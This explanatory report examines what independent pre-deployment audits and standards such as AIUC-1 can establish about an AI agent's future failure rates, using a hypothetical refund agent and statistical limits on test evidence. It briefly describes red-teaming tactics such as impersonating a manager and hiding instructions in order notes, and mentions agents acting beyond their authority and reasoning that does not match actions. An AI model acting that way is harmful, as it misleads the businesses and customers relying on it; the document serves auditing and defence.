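# Independent pre-deployment audits of AI systems and what they can establish about future behaviour

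## What is an independent audit of an AI system before deployment?

An independent pre-deployment audit is a check of an AI system by an outside party before the system goes into use. The auditor compares the system, or the company behind it, with stated criteria, often runs tests, and reports to people deciding whether to buy the system, insure it or allow it on the market. Company accounts, aircraft and electrical goods have gone through outside checks for decades, but AI auditing is still a small field. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

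Suppose an online retailer plans to let an AI system answer customers and issue refunds. The system reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the retailer's policy allows a refund, and sends the money without an employee's approval. Before deploying the system, the retailer hires an outside firm to audit it. The firm could confirm that the payment software blocks any refund above $200. It could also pose as a thousand customers and count the refunds the system wrongly pays. The retailer would most like to know how many wrong refunds the system will pay next year, but it is much less clear that an outside firm can certify anything about that. AI systems have made similar mistakes before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) places refund policies that AI systems made up in 2022 at the mild end of a range of incidents that had reached wrongful-death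 suits by 2025.

The retailer's system is an AI agent: it takes a goal in ordinary language, plans, and acts through tools with little or no human approval. It is built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company usually trains and supplies. The retailer, or a vendor working for it, adds written instructions (the prompt), the refund policy, access to the order database, and a payment tool with its own limits. Two retailers using the same foundation model can have agents that behave quite differently.

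An audit is a structured check, by someone other than the developer, of a system or organisation against stated criteria. Developers have better access to the relevant material, but *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, includes a warning that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Criteria published as a set of requirements are called a standard. A certificate is a statement that the audited system met the standard's requirements, for a stated scope and period. Its worth depends on the standard, and critics use "audit-washing" to mean presenting a pass on a weak audit as proof of safety.

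Auditors test agents in two main ways. In a performance evaluation, they give the agent the kind of work it will do in use, such as typical refund requests in their usual proportions, and record how well it does. In red teaming, they try to make it fail, for example by claiming to be the store manager or hiding an instruction in the notes attached to an order. Red teaming yields a list of weaknesses and some idea of how bad a failure can get, but not an estimate of how often the agent will fail in use. If an agent gives in to 30 of 1,000 hostile messages, the retailer should not expect it to mishandle 3% of real customers, because few real customers are attackers and the count depends on how skilled the red teamers were.

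### What an audit report can claim

A report on the retailer's agent could claim that safeguards exist, that the agent behaved in a certain way under test, or that it will behave that way later. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but readers easily assume that one establishes the next.

To establish that a safeguard exists, the auditor reads the payment tool's code, finds the $200 refund limit, checks that the live settings match, and perhaps attempts a larger refund to confirm that the software refuses it. This may take only a day. How well the result predicts future behaviour depends on the type of safeguard. A limit in the payment software holds whatever the model writes, so proof that it exists is strong evidence that no single refund will exceed $200, as long as nobody edits the code. A line in the prompt telling the model to refuse refunds after 30 days is also a safeguard,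 but the model may not follow it, and the auditor cannot learn how often it does by reading the prompt.

To make a claim about behaviour under test, an auditor must know exactly which model, prompt and tools were in place, and must also have a set of test conversations, a rule for scoring them and a record of every outcome. If the agent wrongly pays six refunds in 1,000 invented conversations, the auditor can fully back a statement about the past, that this configuration wrongly paid six refunds in those conversations on that date. Even so, the count depends on the scoring. If the refund policy is vague about opened packaging, two scorers may disagree about which refunds were wrong, and the count could as well have been four or fifteen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations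 that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

Now suppose the auditor also forecasts in the report that there will be about six wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations over the coming year. The test record alone does not establish this. The auditor would also need grounds for thinking that the invented conversations resemble those of real customers, that the retailer and its model supplier will not change the agent, and that the agent behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Customers' behaviour would also have to stay the same, and it may not if a phrase that reliably produces refunds starts to circulate online. The auditor can investigate some of these conditions before deployment, but others depend on events that have not happened yet.

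Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that this gets harder as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds new sources of variation. Neither considers testing pointless, and Mallen said it has produced fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. But that is a broad finding about how current systems tend to act, and a retailer cannot use it to predict how many refunds its system will issue.

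NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, says in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that audits should at least be able to validate a company's claims about a system's performance and limitations and the controls around it. Its fuller list of questions, in *Independent Evaluations*, includes whether the system is fit for purpose in its "intended, likely, or actual deployment context". An auditor can hardly judge fitness for the "likely" context without forecasting. Auditors may prefer to avoid forecasts because they could be held liable for false assurance, as financial auditors can be. One organisation that advised the agency raised this risk and argued that audits should therefore stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Those would include whether an agent has a refund limit, but not how it will treat next year's customers.

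### Models, agents and companies

An auditor may examine a foundation model, a configured agent or a whole company, and a good result for one does not apply to the others.

People who test foundation models mostly want to know what a model can do, such as help someone hack a network or build a biological weapon, and whether it tends to lie or do things nobody assigned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Research nonprofits do much of the other testing, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and SecureBio, which specialises in biology. Developers take part by choice. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the US government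 vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that participation is voluntary under that order too. A retailer learns very little from these tests about how its own system will handle refunds, because the testers never saw its prompt, its policy or its payment tool.

A configured agent is the foundation model plus everything the deploying company has added. Audits of agents are newer and more commercial. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells testing and certification, launched a scheme that tests finished applications such as chatbots. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* explains that testing the finished product captures the effects of a company's own data, prompts and guardrails, which a test of the bare model would miss. Accounting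 firms have also entered the market. The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* describes how one firm reviewed agents that carry out customer-identity, money-laundering and sanctions checks for banks. The reviewers looked at accuracy and stability, whether a reader can trace each decision, and how the vendor manages changes. A human must review these agents' work before any final decision, so they are more tightly supervised than the retailer's system. Another accounting firm, Sensiba (2026), has announced its accreditation, meaning formal recognition of its competence, to audit against AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for individual agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its first client was Cresta, which provides an AI platform for customer service.

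An audit of a whole company examines how it governs its AI work. The main certificate for this is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. Certification covers the company's processes and doesn't require anyone to test a particular AI agent, so a certified company can still run a poor refund agent. Accredited certification is also recent in this area. ANAB, a US accreditation body, granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba's history of its own AI practice.

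The developers of the most advanced models are a special case, because their internal decisions affect every product that other companies build on those models. Brundage and colleagues give the fullest definition of an audit for these developers, which they call frontier AI auditing. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. In such an audit, third parties rigorously verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The definition includes internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, so a set of tests on a released model would not meet it.

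The retailer falls outside this definition because it only deploys what others have built. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless argue that an audit of a downstream company like this one would be fully credible only if the underlying frontier system had also been audited. As of December 2025, they judged that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of their lowest level of assurance. The paper's many co-authors include employees of METR and AIUC, both of which do the kind of work it recommends.

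In 2026, after AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked business and government websites, leading developers promised more outside scrutiny. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check their controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this question open. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had gone further and engaged the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company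 with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

### Who relies on the results

Buyers are the most direct users of an audit. A bank or retailer choosing between vendors rarely has the staff to test an agent itself, and a shared outside assessment saves each customer from repeating the work. Commercial demand seems real, though much of the evidence for it comes from firms that sell audits. BSI, for instance, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Buyers need to consider an agent's future behaviour, since they will run it for months or years after reading the report.

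Insurers depend on forecasts even more heavily because they must set the premium, the price of cover for a fixed period, before they know how much they will pay in claims for covered losses. The loss ratio is the insurer's claims costs divided by the premiums it collects, so an insurer that collects $1 million and pays out $600,000 has a loss ratio of 60%.

In older lines of business, insurers estimate future claims from past ones. Trout and colleagues argue that this will work badly for AI agents, because the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months and loss records describe systems that companies no longer run. They want insurers to use scores from performance evaluations instead. If the retailer's agent handles 50,000 conversations a month and the test rate of six wrong refunds in 1,000 holds, the retailer can expect 300 wrong refunds a month.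 If the true rate in use is three times the test rate, it can expect 900, and an insurer that priced for 300 loses money. Trout works for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in insurers adopting such tests. The argument about outdated loss data does not depend on that interest, but whether test scores can replace claims history is an empirical question.

Courts consider an audit after something has gone wrong. A judge may have to decide whether the retailer took reasonable care when it switched the agent on. The law has not settled what reasonable care with AI requires, so Brundage and colleagues expect a credible audit to help a company show that it took such care. The audit report could also count against the retailer. If the auditors found six wrong refunds in 1,000 tests, that is evidence that the retailer could have foreseen some wrong refunds, and a court might ask what it did about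 them.

Regulators have begun to write audits into law, but unevenly. Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need an outside conformity assessment before they can go on the market. The requirements for one large group of these systems, including certain biometric systems, now apply from December 2027. The Act recommends outside evaluators for developers of large general-purpose models but does not require them. California enacted two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. A regulator who must decide before release has no record of the system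 in use, and so relies more on the auditor's forecast than someone who can wait for complaints from the first year of use.

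## How is an AI agent audited against a standard?

An auditor who works from a standard takes a published list of requirements and looks for evidence on each one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of studies on auditing AI systems as assembled products, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and that over 66% were concepts or proposals. Commercial auditors have moved faster. They can audit individual agents against AIUC-1, a standard whose full list of requirements is public.

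AIUC earns money from the standard by running the tests, issuing the certificates and selling insurance for certified agents, so its claims about what a certificate is worth call for some caution. The requirements are easier to judge because AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the July 2026 release. AIUC sent the requirements that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, together with comments on draft guidance for banks.

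### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 release has 51 live requirements in six domains. Each requirement has a code. For example, D003 is the third requirement in domain D. AIUC lists more specific controls under each one and divides them into "shoulds", which are the core of the requirement, and "mays", which are optional supplements.

| Domain | Requirements | Typical evidence from the company | Tests by outsiders |
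|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Data policies, access limits, filters for personal data and passwords | None |
| B. Security | 10 | Input filters, user permissions, limits on which systems the agent can reach | Resistance to attack (B001) |
| C. Safety | 12 | A list of risks, the company's own tests before launch, output filters | Harmful outputs (C010), out-of-scope outputs (C011), other risks on the company's list (C012) |
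| D. Reliability | 4 | Accuracy checks, limits on the agent's use of tools | Hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact (D002), and tool calls (D004) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Failure plans, named approvers, checks on suppliers, activity logs | None |
| F. Society | 2 | The foundation model developer's test results on hacking and on weapons of mass destruction | None |

Some of the 51 requirements are optional. The July text does not show which ones are mandatory, but AIUC marks them in an online registry, which it treats as the authoritative version. Elsewhere in its submission AIUC names five optional requirements, and there are probably others: flagging risky outputs for human review (C007), monitoring outputs by risk category (C008), giving users a way to intervene (E009), a quality management system (E013) and a transparency policy (E017). Aguardic, a software vendor,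 reported in March 2026 that all the data and privacy requirements were mandatory but only some of the security requirements were. A certified company may therefore have neither C007 nor C008, which are among the controls most likely to catch a refund agent's mistakes after launch.

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testers, who must repeat their work at least every three months. Under C002 the company tests its own system before launch, and under B004 it simulates attacks on the interfaces through which other software reaches the agent. The evidence for nearly all the other requirements is documents, settings, code and logs. For example, E001 to E003 call for written plans that name who takes charge after a security breach, a harmful output or a costly hallucination. An auditor can easily confirm that such a plan exists. The plan may limit the damage from a failure, but it has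 little effect on how often the agent fails.

Some requirements with technical-sounding titles also rely on documents. The core control under A004, on protecting trade secrets, is guidance telling users what confidential material to keep out of the system, and software that detects such material is supplementary. For the two requirements on society, the core evidence is the model developer's test results, which describe the foundation model, not the agent the company built on it. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because documentation alone can satisfy requirements there.

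The July text sets no pass marks for the tests. The core controls under D004, which covers testing tool calls, require a company to appoint qualified assessors, test every quarter, and document the scope, results and repairs. Read literally, these controls could be met with an agent that failed many tests, as long as the company recorded the failures and tracked the fixes. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, state that certification also requires meeting "certain benchmarks" in quarterly evaluations, but they give no figures. AIUC may well apply a fixed threshold internally, but a reader of the published text cannot tell whether an agent would pass if it paid one wrong refund in 1,000 attempts, or if it paid fifty.

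The July text contains only one percentage that resembles a threshold, and it concerns changes to a system. Under E004, a company decides which changes need formal approval, and AIUC gives a 10% swing in evaluation scores as an example of one that does. This helps the company manage its own releases but does not set a minimum score.

This gap affects whether an outsider can check the result. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim about an agent is auditable only if the policy, scope, records and decision rule are fixed before the check and the records can be obtained. The paper derives these conditions from a formal model and does not test them in practice, but its point about the decision rule is hard to dispute. If nobody outside AIUC knows the rule, a buyer has to take the pass on trust.

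### From scoping to renewal

A company submits its agent for certification, an accredited auditor examines the controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Schellman, the audit firm that Desai heads, became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas outside accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify against ISO 42001. AIUC gave Sensiba, for example, provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, and full accreditation after a "witness audit", in which Sensiba audited Cresta under AIUC's scrutiny.

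A first AIUC-1 certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, gives a range of four to ten weeks, depending on how mature the company's AI governance already is.

The audit starts with scoping, when the company decides which agents to include. Schellman suggests beginning with those that make the most decisions alone, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. The company has a lot of freedom in this choice because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The scope determines which requirements apply. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki entry, records that AIUC added a scoping questionnaire about an agent's capabilities in the first quarter of 2026. The retailer's agent pays refunds through a tool, so it should fall under the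 tool-call tests in D004, which apply to agents with the "Automation" capability. Those tests presumably would not apply to a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours.

AIUC staff then carry out a gap assessment, comparing the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the requirements. They might find that the retailer has a $200 limit in its payment software but no plan for contacting customers the agent has misled, and no record of who approved the current prompt. AIUC also helps the company close the gaps by rewriting policies or adding technical safeguards. This bears on AIUC's independence, because it will later test and certify the same agent.

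Technical testing comes after the gaps are closed, so the results apply to the repaired agent. AIUC runs thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, looking for hallucinations, leaked data, harmful outputs, unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. UiPath, which sells office-automation software and contributed to AIUC-1, went through more than 2,000 risk scenarios for a certification covering three of its products. Its announcement omits how many scenarios the agents failed and how the scenarios were divided among products and risks.

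Trout and colleagues call AIUC's tests "performance evaluations". That term overstates what the tests measure if they are mainly attacks, and Schellman and Sensiba both describe them as adversarial. Some tests, such as those for hallucination, may well use ordinary questions, but AIUC publishes no breakdown.

When a test turns up a failure, the company is supposed to name someone responsible for fixing it and set a deadline based on how serious the failure is. AIUC's submission also envisages a retest. Suppose 12 hostile messages trick the refund agent, the retailer adds a line to the prompt, and the tester sends the same 12 messages again. If all 12 now fail, the retailer knows it has blocked those messages, but not whether a differently worded one would get through. To find out, the tester needs new messages of the same kind. A report that gives only the final result would make the agent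 look better than the evidence warrants.

The accredited auditor then formally checks the controls. Sensiba's auditors review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an "Operational Controls Audit", covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The auditor judges whether the evidence conforms to the standard and writes a report. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The company receives a certificate, a full audit report and a badge to show customers, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*.

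Because auditors examine production code and logs, companies often seek certification for products already in use. UiPath's products were on the market, as was BlackLine's finance software. BlackLine announced its certification in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). For a retailer that buys such a product, the audit still comes before the retailer's own deployment. A retailer that builds a new agent and seeks a certificate before launch can show auditors only logs from its own trials, because it has no customer records yet.

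The certificate is valid for 12 months. During that time, the agent must go through new technical tests at least every three months, and the company must complete its own quarterly tasks, such as reviewing who can change the agent's settings (B007). Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and recommends that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results. Fin's guide describes the quarterly tests as a condition for keeping the certificate valid, but the July text does not specify how bad the results of a retest must be before AIUC withdraws the certificate.

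The company is reassessed at the end of the year, by which time AIUC will have revised the standard several times. Aguardic counted 49 requirements in March 2026, and the July release has 51. One addition, A008, covers agents that leak passwords and other credentials. A company certified in March would not have had to produce evidence on it, but its badge would look the same as one from August.

More accountants are likely to do this work. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The partners present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from these systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

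### The refund agent's evidence

AIUC's submission includes a short hypothetical case, similar to the retailer's agent, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The case shows how much different pieces of evidence under the same requirement can establish. The requirement, D003, is meant to ensure that the agent uses only approved tools and stays within its authority and transaction limits.

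The evidence for D003.1 is the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls. The retailer would show the auditor that the agent can reach two tools, the order lookup and the refund function, and that the payment software checks each request before carrying it out. A good check covers the details of the request as well as the choice of tool, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls binding authorisation to arguments. If the software confirms only that the agent may use the refund function, it authorises a $150 refund to a stranger's card. It blocks that refund if it also checks the order number, the amount and the card used for the purchase.

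D003.2 covers rate limits and transaction caps. If the retailer allows 400 refunds a day, the $200 limit on each refund means the agent cannot pay out more than $80,000 a day, whatever customers type. The auditor can establish this by checking the settings and trying a few times to exceed them. Actual losses would normally be far lower, since most refunds are legitimate, but the $80,000 limit holds even if the agent behaves much worse in use than it did in testing.

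Under D003.3 the retailer supplies records of tool calls, which show what the agent did, including calls that the software refused. However, someone could delete embarrassing entries and sign the shortened log again, and it would still pass a check for tampering. AIUC lists tamper-evident logs with detectable gaps under E015, but only as a supplement. An auditor could find refunds missing from the log by comparing it with the payment provider's statement.

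AIUC also warns against relying on the agent's explanation of why it issued a refund, because a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took. It recommends recording inputs, tool calls, approvals and results, and treating any explanation from the model as unverified. In the retailer's case, the log should show that the order was 41 days old when the agent refunded it, which is much stronger evidence than the agent's statement that the order qualified.

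D003.4 is an optional control that requires human approval for sensitive actions. The retailer might require an employee to approve every refund above $100. The workflow settings would show that the agent has to wait for a decision, and the approval records would show what employees decided. If employees approved all 400 requests in a week within a few seconds each, the control would be in place but catch very little. An auditor who only checks that the approval button works would miss this.

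The evidence for D004.1 comes from outside testers, who try to get the agent to act without authority, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its scope. They might claim to be a store manager, ask about another customer's order, or ask the agent to change a delivery address. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of AIUC's registry entry, the test is mandatory and the report must contain the risks tested, the method, the findings and a record of repairs with deadlines. The entry specifies no minimum number of attempts.

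The D004.1 tests add little evidence about the $200 limit but a good deal about the 30-day rule, which exists only in the prompt. They are the only evidence under D003 and D004, before customers use the agent, of whether it follows that rule.

Even so, these controls could miss the retailer's most ordinary worry, a refund that breaks its policy. If a customer politely asks for $60 back on day 40 and the agent agrees, the agent has used an approved tool, stayed under both limits and logged the payment, and no human approval was necessary. D004 covers this only if the testers count a breach of the refund policy as an "unauthorized" action. AIUC-1 leaves it to the retailer to add wrong refunds to its own list of risks, which would remove the doubt because C012 requires outside testers to cover additional high-risk outputs on that list.

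### How AIUC-1 compares with other standards

Companies can have their AI work audited against several standards, which differ in what the auditor examines. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards, using the published text of each. They disclose that AIUC employs some of them. The table follows their comparison, except for the remark on AIUC-1's unpublished benchmarks.

| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
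|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's system for managing AI | An organisation's AI risks; voluntary guidance with no certificate | Controls for systems built on language models, mainly for cybersecurity | Identified AI agents |
| Performance testing | Required, with no benchmark | Recommended, with no benchmark | Required, with no benchmark | Quarterly, against unpublished benchmarks |
| Revision | Every few years, probably five | Every few years | Schedule unknown | Every quarter |
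| Hallucination | No mention | Named as a risk, with recommended measures | Falls under a general check on outputs | Own requirements, including a quarterly outside test |

An ISO 42001 certificate covers a company's processes, so it gives the least information about any one agent. Companies must carry out a risk assessment and an impact assessment for their AI systems, and an auditor checks that the process works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one point in the standard that relates to agents specifically, the mention of "degree of autonomy" as a factor to consider.

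The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is free guidance that organisations apply themselves. STAR for AI, from the industry group the Cloud Security Alliance, is more like AIUC-1, because auditors work through a detailed list of technical controls. Much of that work concerns policy and procedure. For example, the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to verify that a company has audit policies for each cloud environment it uses and has built audit procedures into its software release process. Its parallel guide for companies that buy AI systems, *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and a check that the people who run the AI do not control the assessment.

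The four standards address the same hallucination differently. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the retailer accepts returns for 60 days, when the real limit is 30. ISO 42001 requires the retailer to define and document how it verifies its AI systems, and a sound procedure could satisfy an auditor without mentioning invented policies. NIST's profile for generative AI covers the problem, which it calls "confabulation", and suggests ways to measure and reduce it, but nobody checks whether the retailer has followed them. The controls used in STAR for AI include a general one on validating outputs, which covers the false statement but doesn't prescribe a remedy.

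In AIUC-1, D001 covers preventing hallucinations and D002 covers testing for them. In the July text, D001 gives fact-checking tools and citations as examples of how a company might meet the core controls, so the retailer could choose something else. Trout and colleagues make D001 sound stricter than it is by writing that it prescribes specific safeguards, such as citations and filters that compare an answer with its source documents. D002 has the same structure as the tool-call test, with quarterly testing by outsiders, records of repairs and no published pass mark. AIUC-1 still differs from ISO 42001 because it requires someone outside the company to test this agent for invented statements.

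Frequent revision helps AIUC-1 keep up with new attacks on agents, which appear every few months and which a standard revised every five years can only address in general terms. But it also makes certificates harder to compare. The first quarterly update of 2026 changed 26 requirements, according to ai-era.pages.dev, so two certificates issued six months apart may rest on noticeably different checks. Trout and colleagues concede that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the ISO standards and "something of a moving target". Anyone comparing certified agents, or the same agent in different years, needs to know which release the auditor used. AIUC recommends that banks record this, along with the date and scope of testing.

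### What a forecaster could use

A buyer who sees only the badge learns that AIUC judged some version of the agent to meet the standard within the past year. An insurer or a cautious buyer can learn much more from the file behind it, if the company agrees to share it.

The hard limits are the most dependable part. A forecaster can multiply the $80,000 daily ceiling in D003.2 by the number of days the retailer would need to notice a problem. If that is three days, the worst case for refunds is $240,000, less whatever the retailer recovers. AIUC suggests that banks track the same quantities, namely the value and speed of the transactions an agent can start and the time it takes to detect and reverse an error. This calculation doesn't require predicting what the model will do, but it does assume that the limits stay unchanged.

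Logs may be the most useful evidence for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, since they can include its dealings with real customers. Someone could check 500 logged refunds against the refund policy and count the mistakes. AIUC-1 does not require this. Its closest requirement, C008, suggests sampling outputs for review but is optional.

The quarterly tests show how results change over time. An agent that resists attack in four consecutive rounds is more reassuring than one with a single good result, but a change between rounds can be hard to interpret. If failures double from March to June, the agent may have got worse or the testers may have found better attacks. A forecaster could tell which if the testers repeated some scenarios in every round and reported those results separately. Repair records show how long the company takes to fix a known weakness, and so how long customers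 may be exposed to the next one.

The test report could be more useful. In its advice to banks, AIUC recommends an evidence package that includes test conditions, data, acceptance criteria, limitations, results, incidents and near misses. The registry entry for D004.1 calls for less, so a forecaster may receive a report that gives the method and findings but not the number of attempts. If the report lists 12 wrongly paid refunds, all since fixed, the forecaster needs to know whether the testers made 100 attempts or 3,000, and how many resembled an ordinary customer's request.

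## What do test results say about how often an agent will fail?

Suppose an auditor draws 5,000 conversations at random from exactly the mix that the retailer's agent will face, scores each one correctly and finds no wrong refunds. Real customers will differ from test customers, but even without that difference, sampling limits what a clean result can show. An agent that gives a wrong refund once in 10,000 conversations on average has a 61% chance of passing all 5,000 tests.

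### What a clean run can rule out

If an agent's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent conversations without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would pass all 5,000 tests only 0.7% of the time, so an auditor who sees a clean run can reasonably conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. The usual convention, called 95% confidence, is to rule out any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/n.

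Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. Kaur works in the research arm of a security vendor, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

| Independent tests, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
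|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. After 5,000 clean tests, the retailer's agent, which handles 50,000 conversations a month, might pay anywhere from zero to 30 wrong refunds in that time. To show that it fails less than once in a million conversations, the auditor would need about 3 million clean tests. The public test sets that Kaur reviewed are far smaller, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing it without a failure.

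When the auditor does find failures, the test results give a range for the true failure rate. For six wrong refunds in 1,000 tests, the exact 95% range is 0.2% to 1.3%, or between 110 and 650 wrong refunds a month. An insurer that prices for 300 could therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if nothing about the agent or its customers changes.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more tests than checking one. If the retailer says a new prompt has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an auditor needs about 3,700 tests of each version for an 80% chance of confirming it, by Kaur's calculation. Many audits would be too small to detect the improvement.

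Readers can't use test results to estimate how often an agent will fail if the report leaves out the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines how AI developers report their safety results, warns that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of attempts and the rounding rule. For example, two failures in 500 attempts become 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

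### Similar tests count for less

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but test writers rarely produce them. They usually think of a type of attack and then write, or have a model write, many versions of it. Suppose the 5,000 conversations are 100 types of attack with 50 versions each. In one type, a customer might falsely claim to be the store manager. An agent that isn't fooled by the first version will probably not be fooled by most of the others, so the fiftieth adds little information.

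Survey statisticians correct for correlated outcomes with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per type and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a type. The correlation is 0 when the result on one variant gives no information about the others, and 1 when all the variants of a type pass or fail together. With 50 variants and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. So 5,000 tests without a failure give about as much evidence as 5,000 / 10.8 ≈ 463 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.06% to about 0.65%.

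Writing more variants of each attack hardly helps, because at the same correlation 100 types of attack can never be worth more than 500 independent tests. The same 5,000 conversations spread over 1,000 types, with five variants each, would be worth about 2,800 independent tests. A buyer who reads that UiPath's products went through more than 2,000 scenarios would therefore want to know how many types of attack those scenarios covered.

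Similar tests make a clean result weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the correlation between their outcomes. The auditor cannot estimate that correlation from a clean run, because every outcome is the same, and has to borrow a value from an earlier round with some failures or from tests of a weaker agent. Depending on the value chosen, the upper limit on the failure rate after 5,000 clean tests is between 0.06% and 3%. Kaur also notes that the design effect is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly when it is large.

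Running the same test several times can also obscure how often a single response fails. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, describes 328 harmful prompts with five sampled responses to each. For four of the prompts, at least one response was worse than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt of four in 328, but users receive single responses, so the rate per response matters more to them. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out that rate, because the report does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

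### Repairs and retests

Suppose the first run of 5,000 independent conversations produces 12 wrong refunds, the retailer repairs the agent, and a rerun of the same 5,000 conversations produces none. The retailer could see those 12 conversations when it made the repairs, so the auditor cannot apply the rule of three to the rerun and report a failure rate below 0.06%.

How much the repairs achieved depends on how many different weaknesses caused the 12 failures. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If the 12 wrong refunds came from 12 different weaknesses, the estimated chance that the next conversation exposes a new one is 12 in 5,000, or 0.24%, the same as the agent's failure rate before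 the repairs. If they came from three weaknesses that each appeared four times, the estimate is zero, and the repairs probably removed most of the problem. An auditor who reports only "12 found, 12 fixed" leaves out how many weaknesses there were and how often each appeared.

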